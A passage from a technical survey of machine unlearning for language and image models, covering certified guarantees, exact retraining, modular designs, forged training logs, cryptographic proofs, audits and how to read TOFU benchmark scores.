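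Newer work has relaxed other requirements. Basaran and colleagues replace the original training data with a similar dataset and add more noise the less similar it is, which would suit developers who no longer have the original data. Their proof assumes that developers know how different the two datasets are, but in practice developers have to estimate this. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that makes fewer passes over the retained data but still needs a regularisation term with a positive coefficient, which adds curvature to the loss.

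A certificate can also fail for a model that meets all these conditions. Developers often choose settings such as the strength of regularisation by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out examples best. If the deleted records were used in that choice, they still influence the setting after the parameters have changed. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that all the approximate unlearning algorithms introduced by 2022 fail when developers tune a model this way.

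### Certificates for neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a certification method that requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss. Earlier certificates for non-convex models required a smooth loss, and many also required developers to know exactly how smooth it was, which is impractical for modern networks.

The method is a noisy form of fine-tuning. It first scales down the model's parameters if they exceed a set size. It then trains on the retained data, limiting the length of each update and adding Gaussian noise to every parameter. This works because a retrained model given the same treatment would end up hard to distinguish from the unlearned one. The initial scaling limits how far apart the two models can start, the limit on updates restricts how much each step can separate them, and the noise gradually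 hides the remaining difference. The developer can then fine-tune normally on the retained data without weakening the guarantee, because this step doesn't use the forget set.

Koloskova and colleagues tested this with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, deleting a random 10% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy phase and then recovered. With the larger classifier, unlearning reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes over the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. The savings shrank further when they used a larger network pretrained on public images and applied unlearning only to its last layers. On the harder CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

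Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be hard to scale to very large models. Each parameter gets its own noise, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the limit on each update stays fixed. At the same noise level per parameter, the noise vector for a seven-billion-parameter model would be almost 600 times as long as for the 20,000-parameter classifier. Dolgova and Stich tested the method on ViT-Tiny, an image transformer far smaller than seven billion parameters. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

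They also argue that guarantees of this kind cannot combine good accuracy with a large saving over retraining. The proof works for any two starting models, so one of them could be a network with random parameters. If a few steps of noisy fine-tuning turned the original model into a good one, the same number of steps would have to turn the random network into a nearly equally good one, which would be a faster way to train from scratch. By this argument, the savings that Koloskova and colleagues report are relative to their particular retraining recipe, and a better recipe might achieve them without the old model.

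Dolgova and Stich's solution is to prove a weaker guarantee. They replace the worst-case distance between starting models with an estimate of the actual distance between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the forget set. They also divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so each step disturbs less of the network. In a test where a model had to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the unlearned model was 83.4% accurate on test images, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. Unlearning took less than a minute, while retraining took 46 minutes.

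The certificate holds only if the estimated distance is right. Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair on the full data and the other with some of the data replaced. If the estimate later turns out to be too low, a developer can recalculate $\varepsilon$ for the same unlearned model, but a very different kind of deletion needs a new estimate. Estimating the distance this way is practical for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it would require many of the training runs that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

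Benarroch and colleagues reduce the noise by adjusting it to the example that the developer wants to delete. During training, they track how much each example affects the parameters, and they add less noise when deleting an example that had little effect. In experiments on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that they left unchanged, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between examples. The certificates require convex losses, and those for training with noise cover only ridge regression, a simple linear method.

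Each of their certificates also covers only one fixed request. That request can include several records deleted together, but a company handling privacy complaints would receive a series of requests. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to a model that keeps learning new tasks while deletion requests arrive, and finds that preserving performance on earlier tasks conflicts with efficient, certified unlearning.

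A "certified" result can also be a statistical bound based on sampling. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds how often an image generator still produces a concept it was supposed to forget. Its theorem also uses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but there $\varepsilon$ is a margin of error and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound is wrong. For example, if 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produced no failures and the checker made no mistakes, a developer could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 3.9%. Developers could apply the same statistics to a language model of any size, since they only need to run the model. But the bound covers only prompts chosen in the same way as the sample, and it does not compare the model with a retrained one.

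### Differential privacy as a guarantee in advance

Differential privacy requires no action when someone asks for a record to be deleted, because the existing model already satisfies the guarantee. The developer adds noise during the original training so that the resulting model would have been about equally likely without any one record. In the inequality above, the model trained on all of $D$ replaces the unlearned model, and the reference is a model trained without that record.

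The weakness of this approach is that the guarantee covers one record at a time. Removing a second record can change the odds by another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the factors multiply. Koloskova and colleagues give the standard rule: a model with an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee for one record has a guarantee of

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\;k\,e^{k\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)$$

for $k$ records. Suppose a developer trains on the TOFU questions with $\varepsilon=0.1$ for each question-answer pair, which is a strong guarantee. The two authors in the easiest task account for 40 pairs, so $\varepsilon$ rises to 4 and the odds can change by a factor of about 55. The hardest task asks the model to forget 20 authors, or 400 pairs. Then $\varepsilon$ is 40 and the factor is more than $10^{17}$, so the guarantee is meaningless. The developer could instead treat everything about one author as a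 single record, but hiding a larger record takes more noise.

Koloskova and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100. Their method reached 60% accuracy with $\varepsilon=1$. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% in 50 passes over the data, even with $\varepsilon=50$, which is a far weaker guarantee.

Methods designed for deletion also have a theoretical advantage. Suriyakumar and Wilson describe results by Sekhari and colleagues on how many records a developer can delete before a convex model's accuracy suffers. With differential privacy, the guaranteed number falls with the square root of the number of parameters, but with an unlearning method that uses the deleted records, it falls only with the fourth root. For a model with 10,000 parameters, leaving other factors aside, the number is divided by 100 with differential privacy and by 10 with the unlearning method.

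*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) applies the protection to the data instead of the model. The developer creates a privacy-protected version of the dataset, and after a deletion the forgotten records can influence the new model only through that version. This makes the guarantee easier to understand, but as with differential privacy, the developer has to set up the protection before training.

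### Exact unlearning and its cost

Another way to prove deletion is to retrain, but only the part of the system that used the data. SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data, makes this cheap for a single deletion, but the saving disappears quickly as requests accumulate. If $k$ deletions fall at random on $S$ shards, they affect on average

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

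of them. With 20 equal shards, one deletion affects a single shard, 10 affect about 8 and 50 affect about 18.5, which means redoing 92% of the training. This is still exact, but it is hardly cheaper than starting over. The cost also depends on where the requests fall, since 50 deletions from a single shard would still affect only one model.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, has no category for certified methods in its table. Exact deletion has nevertheless worked on language models with billions of parameters, though only for training that the developer had prepared in advance. In *Unlearning at Scale*, the researcher X (2025) trained existing models further while recording everything needed to repeat the run, including the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete some examples, X returned to a copy of the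 model saved before it was first trained on them, then repeated the rest of the training with those examples replaced by blanks that had no effect.

The result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without the deleted examples. This held for all 2,775,208,960 parameters of the largest model, Pythia 2.8B, after a random 5% of the examples were removed. It also held for Llama 3.2 1B after 400 of the 4,000 TOFU pairs were deleted. The proof covers only the recorded training, on a single graphics processor with fixed software, and not what the models learned in their original training. A developer cannot apply it later to a model trained without such records.

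X's method also saves little time. Repeating the run for Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. If a developer deletes one example from a random position, the first affected step is on average halfway through training, so half the training has to be repeated. With 20 random examples, an average of 95% has to be repeated.

The TOFU run also shows how a proof of deletion can differ from a benchmark score. On TOFU's usual measure, the model was almost the same before and after deletion, and both versions differed clearly from the benchmark's official retrained model. X draws no conclusion from this, because the official model came from a different training run and nobody had measured how much the fine-tuning had taught the model about the authors. An exact deletion can change a score very little if the deleted examples had little effect to begin with.

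### Removable modules

Modular language models apply the idea of sharding to whole datasets. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built one with 37 billion parameters. They first trained a model on public text, then added seven experts, which are sub-networks that the model can use when processing a token. They trained each expert on a separate dataset, such as news, mathematics or Reddit posts, while keeping the public model's parameters fixed. If the owner of the news data withdraws it, the developer can delete the news expert without retraining. In a test, deleting this expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

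This guarantee covers only the removal of a whole dataset. To remove a single article, the developer would have to retrain the news expert, and removing something from the public text would affect the entire model. An optional last step adjusts how the model chooses between its experts. All the experts are present during this step, so one that the developer later removes could leave a small trace in how the model chooses between the others. The strict guarantee therefore applies to the version without this step.

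In a smaller comparison with three experts, that version averaged 46.7 points across 24 tasks. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice the computation and 46.3 with equal computation. The loss in performance from keeping the data separate is therefore moderate. Shi and colleagues also tested whether users could extract training documents while an expert was in place. Given the opening of a document from the mathematics data, the model produced a close copy of the text in 0.7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had not seen the data. For private data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

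Other modular designs aim to make a skill removable but don't prove that its influence is gone. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Text on virology always updates the virology module. In their main experiment, it also updates the shared parameters about half the time, because this helps the model learn the subject, so some of the text's influence remains after the developer removes the module. In their experiments, the resulting model performed much like one trained without that text, and it resisted retraining on the subject better than models that were unlearned after training. *Pristine Models* (2026), which also trains a detachable part for unsafe knowledge, found that such knowledge separates poorly unless the developer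 explicitly controls which part of the model learns it.

### Leaving the data out

The simplest way to guarantee that a model has not learned from certain documents is to remove them before training. A model trained on the filtered data is already equivalent to one retrained without those documents, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero for them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example. Each change to the list of excluded documents would require another full training run, so filtering suits material that a developer knows in advance to exclude.

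The guarantee depends on finding all the documents. When Roland and colleagues trained with incomplete labels, filtering removed the targeted skills much less well than their modules did.

Even a perfect filter guarantees only which text the model has seen, and a model can learn the same ability from other text. Roland and colleagues measured this by training one model on a set of children's stories and another on the same set without any stories about deadlines or time limits. The filtered model predicted deadline stories as well as the other model had after 65% of its training, because most of what it needed was in the remaining stories. Technical subjects may overlap less with the rest of the data. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on excluded subjects grew with model size.

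An attacker can also supply the missing data. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed skills by fine-tuning the filtered models on about half a million tokens from the excluded subjects, but the models remained well behind. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary. Citing O'Brien and colleagues, they expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the skills even in a filtered model.

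## Checking whether removal can be shown from the finished model

The proofs described so far are about unlearning procedures. Someone who has asked a company to delete their data usually sees only the result, which is at best the new parameters and often just a chat window. No one can prove from the finished model alone that the data's influence is gone, so the evidence has to come from how the developer produced the model.

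### The same model from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that parameters alone cannot prove unlearning, because training with or without a given example can lead to the same parameters. The paper compares a trained model to a Lego castle built from blocks lent by several friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants theirs back, nobody can tell from the castle whose block is in it.

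The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how this happens. Its gradient on a number $z$ is $w-z$. Developers usually train on a small batch of examples at a time and move the parameters by the batch's average gradient, multiplied by a learning rate. Suppose the training data includes 2, 3, 5 and 6, the model is at $w=0$ and the learning rate is 0.5. A step on the batch {2, 6} gives

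$$w=0-0.5\times\frac{(0-2)+(0-6)}{2}=2,$$

and a step on the batch {3, 5} gives

$$w=0-0.5\times\frac{(0-3)+(0-5)}{2}=2.$$

If someone asks the developer to delete the 6, the developer can leave the model unchanged and say that this step used 3 and 5. The value 2 is consistent with that claim.

Exact matches are rarer in larger models, but near matches are easy to find if the batches are big, because the averages of large random batches all lie close to the same mean. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the update from a single example and $b$ the batch size. The probability that a batch's average update is at least $\epsilon$ away from the mean is then at most

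$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting examples can extend almost any dataset so that a completely separate dataset can reproduce each step of training on the extended one, to within any tolerance above zero.

They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that had used the image to be deleted, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters were about $10^{-6}$ from the real ones. When they drew from a pool of only 1,000 images, the distance was still below $10^{-4}$.

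Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness to a retrained model's parameters cannot define unlearning, since a developer could meet that definition without changing anything. They would define unlearning by the algorithm used and require evidence that the developer ran it. The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee already defines unlearning by the algorithm, because it relates two procedures rather than two individual models. Someone still has to check that the developer ran the certified procedure.

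### Forged training logs

A training log could serve as such evidence if it includes saved copies of the model, the batch used at each step and all the settings. An auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that each result is close to the next saved copy. The auditor has to allow small differences, because computers round numbers and different hardware may add them in a different order.

Researchers designed these logs to prove who trained a model. A thief who has stolen only the final model would find it hard to invent the entire training history. Faking a deletion is much easier for the developer, who has the genuine log and only needs to replace the batches that contain the deleted example. In the example above, they would write {3, 5} where the log had {2, 6}.

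Later papers dispute how well forging works in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the result varies when someone honestly repeats a training step, using several types of network, including transformers. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor with a suitably tight tolerance would catch them. A stricter auditor could demand zero error, and Baluta and colleagues had already proved that existing forgeries cannot achieve that. Honest developers sometimes can, as X's bit-for-bit replays showed, but only with the original hardware and software. Suliman and colleagues consider that requirement unrealistic as a general rule.

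Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacement examples are. For a data point with $d$ dimensions and a sufficiently small tolerance $\epsilon$, they show under some regularity conditions that the volume of replacements shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $r$ is a number below $d$ that depends on how the model's gradients vary with the data. With $d=10$ and $r=2$, a tolerance ten times tighter makes this bound 10,000 times smaller. A forger would therefore need unusual examples, and an auditor could in principle find them by testing whether the claimed training data looks natural.

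These replies weaken the case against logs, but they don't help anyone who has only the finished model. They also don't rule out better forgeries. Thudi and colleagues had already warned of an arms race between forging and checking, and their definition of a valid log doesn't restrict the order in which a developer uses the data. Restricting the order might make forgery harder, because a forger has to choose batches based on their gradients.

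### Different results from the same data

Conversely, two models can learn from exactly the same data and respond differently to the same unlearning method. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trace this to the training of language models in stages, for example on web text, then on instructions, then on refusals of harmful requests. The order of the stages affects the parameters, and an unlearning method may not have access to that order.

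Their result applies to local unlearning, which they define as any method that needs only gradients computed on the forget set. This includes the basic forms of gradient ascent and NPO, but not versions that also train on the retain set.

The proof uses linear regression with so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well. Each training stage fits one dataset, with inputs $X$ and answers $y$, and penalises movement away from the parameters of the previous stage, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$:

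$$\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+\mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2.$$

One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A. With random data they almost certainly end up with different parameters. Both then take the same gradient-ascent steps on a forget set of $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their parameters at the start and $\eta$ is the step size, the difference after $t$ steps is

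$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\Big)^{t}\,\Delta_0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The forget set's answers cancel out of this formula, so they cannot pull the two models together. Each step stretches the difference in the directions that the forget-set inputs occupy and leaves it unchanged in all others.

Yu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on $d_t$, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test examples. After some initial number of steps,

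$$d_t\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_U^2\,\lVert P_U\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

$P_U\Delta_0$ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the stretched directions, $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly the test examples respond to those directions, and $\rho$ is an average growth rate that increases with the step size. All three are positive with probability one if there are at least as many test examples as forget-set examples. With $\rho=0.1$, the bound grows by a factor of $1.1^{48}$, or about 97, in 24 steps.

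If two models predict 2.0 and 2.1 for a forget-set example whose true answer is 5, gradient ascent pushes both predictions away from 5. When $\rho$ is 0.1, the gap between the predictions widens by 10% at every step. After 24 steps it has grown from 0.1 to almost 1, so the squared gap is 97 times as large.

Suppose both models should match a single retrained model. If each is within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of it, the squared distance between them is at most $4\epsilon$. Once the lower bound on that distance passes $4\epsilon$, at least one model's squared distance from the retrained model must exceed $\epsilon$. The method cannot correct for this by treating the models differently, because it has no information about which order produced which model.

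The theorem applies only after enough steps, and gradient ascent wrecks a model anyway if it runs for long. In the example above, both predictions fall below −23. Developers stop much earlier, so the theorem does not settle whether a short run could bring both models close to the target.

### Four training orders

Yu and colleagues tested short runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: general instructions, the TOFU questions about invented authors, school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They used the refusals as the forget set because they needed a realistic stage to remove. They did not want to make models less safe, and they kept the results private.

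They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and kept the other three stages in the same order. This is a good design because retraining without the refusals would follow the same steps for all four versions, so they share a reference. If the versions behave very differently from one another after unlearning, at most one can be close to that reference.

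The researchers then applied gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO without the comparison to the original model. The versions diverged within a few steps, including some pairs that had started with nearly identical predictions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, varied by more than 20% depending on the training order.

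Recently learned material was usually the hardest to forget. Gradient ascent on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first and by only 2.9 when it came last. Yu and colleagues report the same pattern for every combination of model and method except one, but their table of scores shows a second exception, SimNPO on the largest Qwen model.

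Training order also affected whether forgetting extended to other wordings. In a separate experiment, a three-billion-parameter Llama model learned two ways of agreeing to each of 40 unsafe requests and one way of refusing. The researchers then used gradient ascent on one of the two agreeing answers. In four of the six possible training orders, only the targeted answer became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted answer first, the other agreeing answer became less likely too. The same method could therefore produce superficial forgetting in one model and deeper forgetting in another that had learned the same answers in a different order.

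Yu and colleagues did not measure how far any version was from a retrained model, so their results show that the versions differ but not which one is closest. Training is expensive, and they repeated the main experiment with several random seeds only on small models. They also tested unlearning on a style of response, and the results may differ for private facts.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not cover methods that use retained data, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or provide certificates. It therefore excludes SISA, X's replays, RMU and the many versions of gradient ascent that also train on the retain set. These methods may still fail to match a retrained model. Yu and colleagues expect methods that use retained data to need more of it as the data becomes more complex, which would reduce their advantage over retraining.

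### Proofs that a procedure was run

If evidence has to come from the unlearning procedure, a developer could prove cryptographically that they ran it. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for doing this with SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation followed its stated rules. Anyone can check a SNARK without repeating the computation, and the proof can keep the inputs secret.

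In the protocol, the developer stores the data records as hashes, which are short codes that change if a record changes. The developer also publishes commitments, each of which fixes a value without revealing it. They then produce separate proofs that they correctly initialised the model, trained it and carried out the unlearning. A user checks these proofs against the commitments. The protocol works with any training and unlearning procedure that the developer can express in the required form.

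This flexibility also limits what a proof establishes. A valid proof that a developer ran SISA's deletion step is good evidence of removal, because the step guarantees it. Gradient ascent has no such guarantee, so proving that a developer ran it does not show that the data's influence is gone.

Proofs of execution do not stop forging either. A developer could perform the computation on the batch {3, 5} and prove it truthfully, and the model would still be the one that had learned from the 6. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines forgery as a game that the developer wins by finding a batch without the deleted data whose gradient is close to that of a batch with it. The paper offers defences against two known strategies, controlling the random sampling of batches and replacing each deleted example with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

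Thudi and colleagues recommended verifiable computation in 2021, but noted that it would also need controls on where the data came from. A proof can show that a listed record was absent from a computation, but a copy of the same text in another record could still have been used. They also expected the checks to cost too much for ordinary users and suggested that a regulator could carry them out instead.

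### An audit of the provider's own model

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose evidence that needs no cryptography. They argue that a company owes a user some demonstration that it honoured a deletion request, and that existing evaluations ignore this. Their audit relies on the fact that the provider has both the original model and the unlearned one. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the provider computes the average gap

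$$G(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\Big],$$

where each probability is conditional on the question and the earlier tokens. If the original model gives every token in an answer a probability of 0.8 and the unlearned model gives each 0.2, the gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A good result is a large gap for the forget set and a small one for the retain set. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retain-set answer, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For an individual request, the provider compares the gap with a threshold.

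Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles and books. On TOFU's largest forget set, with an eight-billion-parameter model, nine methods scored above 0.96. Gradient ascent scored 0.62, and CEU, which suppresses the correct next token, scored 0.80. These scores are somewhat generous because Tiwary and colleagues computed the gap and three alternatives to it, then reported the best of the four for each method.

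They then introduced GapWiden, which trains the unlearned model directly on the gap the audit measures. It penalises the model whenever the gap on a forget-set answer is below 6, and holds the gap on retained answers near zero. With this step, both gradient ascent and CEU reached a perfect audit score in the same test.

A large gap is a risk, because unusual answers can reveal to outsiders which data someone asked to delete. A second step, GapVeil, is meant to hide this. The original model drafts an answer to each question. If the draft's gap is above a threshold, the system rejects the draft, blocks its content words and tries again, up to three times. On MUSE's news articles, GapVeil also blocked correct answers about retained material, and the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

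It is debatable whether any of this is evidence of deletion. Tiwary and colleagues argue that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer, so developers have to build the evidence in deliberately. They say GapWiden puts the deletion into the parameters, where it should resist superficial recovery, and report that the method also improved forgetting scores. They describe their definition of auditability as a starting point. The audit has some value, because a provider who ignored a request and left the model unchanged would have a gap of zero.

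But once a provider trains on the audited quantity, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. GapWiden lowers the probability of particular answers to particular questions, and a model can do that while keeping the same facts in other wordings. The experiments do not test the claim about recovery. The target gap is also not based on a retrained model. A gap of 6 means the average token has become about 400 times less likely, for example by falling in probability from 0.8 to 0.002. TOFU answers often repeat the wording of the question, which a retrained model would still predict easily, so its gap would probably be much smaller. GapWiden may therefore move a model further from the retrained one while improving its audit score.

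The complete system is even harder to describe as deletion, because the original model still writes the answers and the unlearned model only decides which to reject. In one example, the original model says that a fictional geologist teaches at the University of Karachi, and CEU alone leaves this answer almost unchanged. With both steps added, the system replies that she has no ties to any educational institution. The user no longer sees the fact, but the company still runs a model trained on it, and the audit score does not distinguish this suppression from deletion.

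Users cannot run the audit either, because it requires both models. Giving them the weights would be dangerous, because they could use the widened gap to extract the data that someone had asked to delete. Tiwary and colleagues therefore assume that the weights stay secret, and warn against using their method on models that anyone can download.

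## Reading a benchmark score

Most papers rely on benchmarks because there is no practical way to prove that a model has unlearned something. A benchmark tests only the model's answers to a fixed list of questions, not everything the model might do.

Since a retrained model is rarely available for comparison, Qiu and colleagues restate the goal of unlearning as a model that no longer memorises the forget set and preserves everything else. Researchers can test this with questions, but it differs from the original goal of matching a retrained model, which might still answer some of those questions correctly.

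### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark usually consists of a model, some material to forget, questions about that material, questions about material to keep, and metrics that turn the answers into scores. Researchers ask the model the questions before and after unlearning.

Whether a benchmark can include a retrained model depends mainly on how the model learned the knowledge to be removed. TOFU and MUSE fine-tune a model on new text and then test methods for making it forget part of that text, called the forget set. Producing the retrained model takes only one more fine-tuning run, on the same text without the forget set. Other benchmarks test the removal of knowledge that a released model learned in its original training, which hardly anyone can repeat.

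Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, call TOFU, MUSE and WMDP the three most cited and used benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports results for all three sizes of TOFU's forget set. In 2026, Tiwary and colleagues tested their audit on TOFU and MUSE. Yoon and colleagues reviewed the leading benchmarks that year, covering TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and RWKU, which is about famous people.

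A reader cannot tell from a benchmark's name which score a paper used. Dorna and colleagues' software lets researchers apply one benchmark's metrics to another, such as MUSE's privacy score to TOFU. Yoon and colleagues point to two papers from 2025 that used TOFU's questions without its retrained model and counted a failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. The results of those two papers are evidence of suppression, although TOFU was built to test for something closer to removal.

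### An early test without a reference

Before any of these benchmarks existed, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned it to continue passages from the books with generic text. When asked to continue "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and the fine-tuned model wrote "a talking cat and a dragon".

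Eldan and Russinovich tested whether their model had unlearned the Harry Potter books using 300 prompts written with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 also sorted the completions by how much knowledge of the books they revealed. A name or detail unique to the books counted five times as much as a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt had not suggested. The resulting familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Because GPT-4 made mistakes in sorting, they also inspected the final model's completions by hand. On 30 further prompts, they measured the probability of next words specific to Harry Potter, and that score fell from 0.244 to 0.006. General ability hardly changed, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, going from 57.7% to 55.7%.

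These scores support the claim that the model rarely reveals knowledge of the books in response to prompts like these. They do not show how a model trained without the books would have responded. That model would probably still know who Harry Potter is from reviews and encyclopedia articles, so the ideal familiarity score may be above zero. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that prompts could miss knowledge that a determined attacker would find, and they released the model so that others could look for it. They had already found a few leaks themselves. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when they asked for fictional schools.

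### TOFU's truth ratio

TOFU provides the missing reference. Its forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the 200 invented authors, each of whom has 20 question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, genre and other details before GPT-4 wrote the answers. In an early version without these instructions, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers". A model could have guessed much about such authors without reading about them.

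The central metric is the truth ratio, which measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer to wrong ones. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same format. For example, one question asks in which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes. The paraphrase says that her primary literary genre is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers says that it is romance. The truth ratio is

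$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that longer answers are not at a disadvantage. If the paraphrase scores 0.6 per token and the wrong answers average 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the model has little preference either way. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have made the exact training sentence unusually likely, even compared with other ways of stating the same fact.

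Maini and colleagues then compare models instead of looking for a particular ratio. They compute a truth ratio for every question in the forget set, for both the unlearned and the retrained model, which gives two lists of numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the gap, $D$, which is the largest difference, over all values of $x$, between the shares of the two lists at or below $x$. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality. A high value is good, and a value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the models.

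A separate score, model utility, measures how well the model retains what it should keep. It combines the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio and the overlap in wording with the right answer, each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low number makes the whole score low. If eight of them are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is only 0.08.

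### Why a pass does not prove equality

How large a gap the test tolerates depends on the number of questions. If each list contains $n$ truth ratios, the formula that Maini and colleagues give for the test simplifies to a largest permitted gap of about

$$D_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the threshold for the p-value. With $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is about 0.30 for 40 questions, 0.14 for 200 and 0.10 for 400.

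Suppose the task is to forget two authors, tested with 40 questions. A truth ratio of 0.8 or less means that a model clearly prefers the right answer. The retrained model has such a ratio on 10 questions (25%) and the unlearned model on 21 (52.5%). If the shares differ by no more than this at any other cutoff, the gap is 0.275 and the p-value is about 0.10. The unlearned model passes, although it clearly prefers the right answer on about twice as many questions as the retrained model does. With the same shares in the 20-author task, which has 400 questions, the p-value would be around $10^{-13}$.

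The p-value measures how surprising the gap would be if the two models were the same. People often mistake it for the probability that the models are the same. With few questions, even a large gap would be unsurprising, so failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. To show that the models are nearly equal, a researcher would have to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Forty questions are far too few to rule out a moderate gap.

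*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the task with two authors and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1. This score is a p-value, and with 40 questions it corresponds to a gap of about 0.10. The same gap on 400 questions would give a p-value of about 0.04, which fails.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. Maini and colleagues used 400 questions about 20 authors to compare a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all the data with one fine-tuned without those 20 authors. The p-value was about $2\times10^{-19}$, which implies a gap of roughly 0.33. With the same gap on 40 questions, the p-value would be about 0.03, so even a model that had forgotten nothing would come close to passing.

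The smaller task has the more lenient test, but none of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed it. Some passed on the larger tasks, but only after the models had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish may assign similar, very low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned about the authors. Forget quality is therefore informative only alongside model utility.

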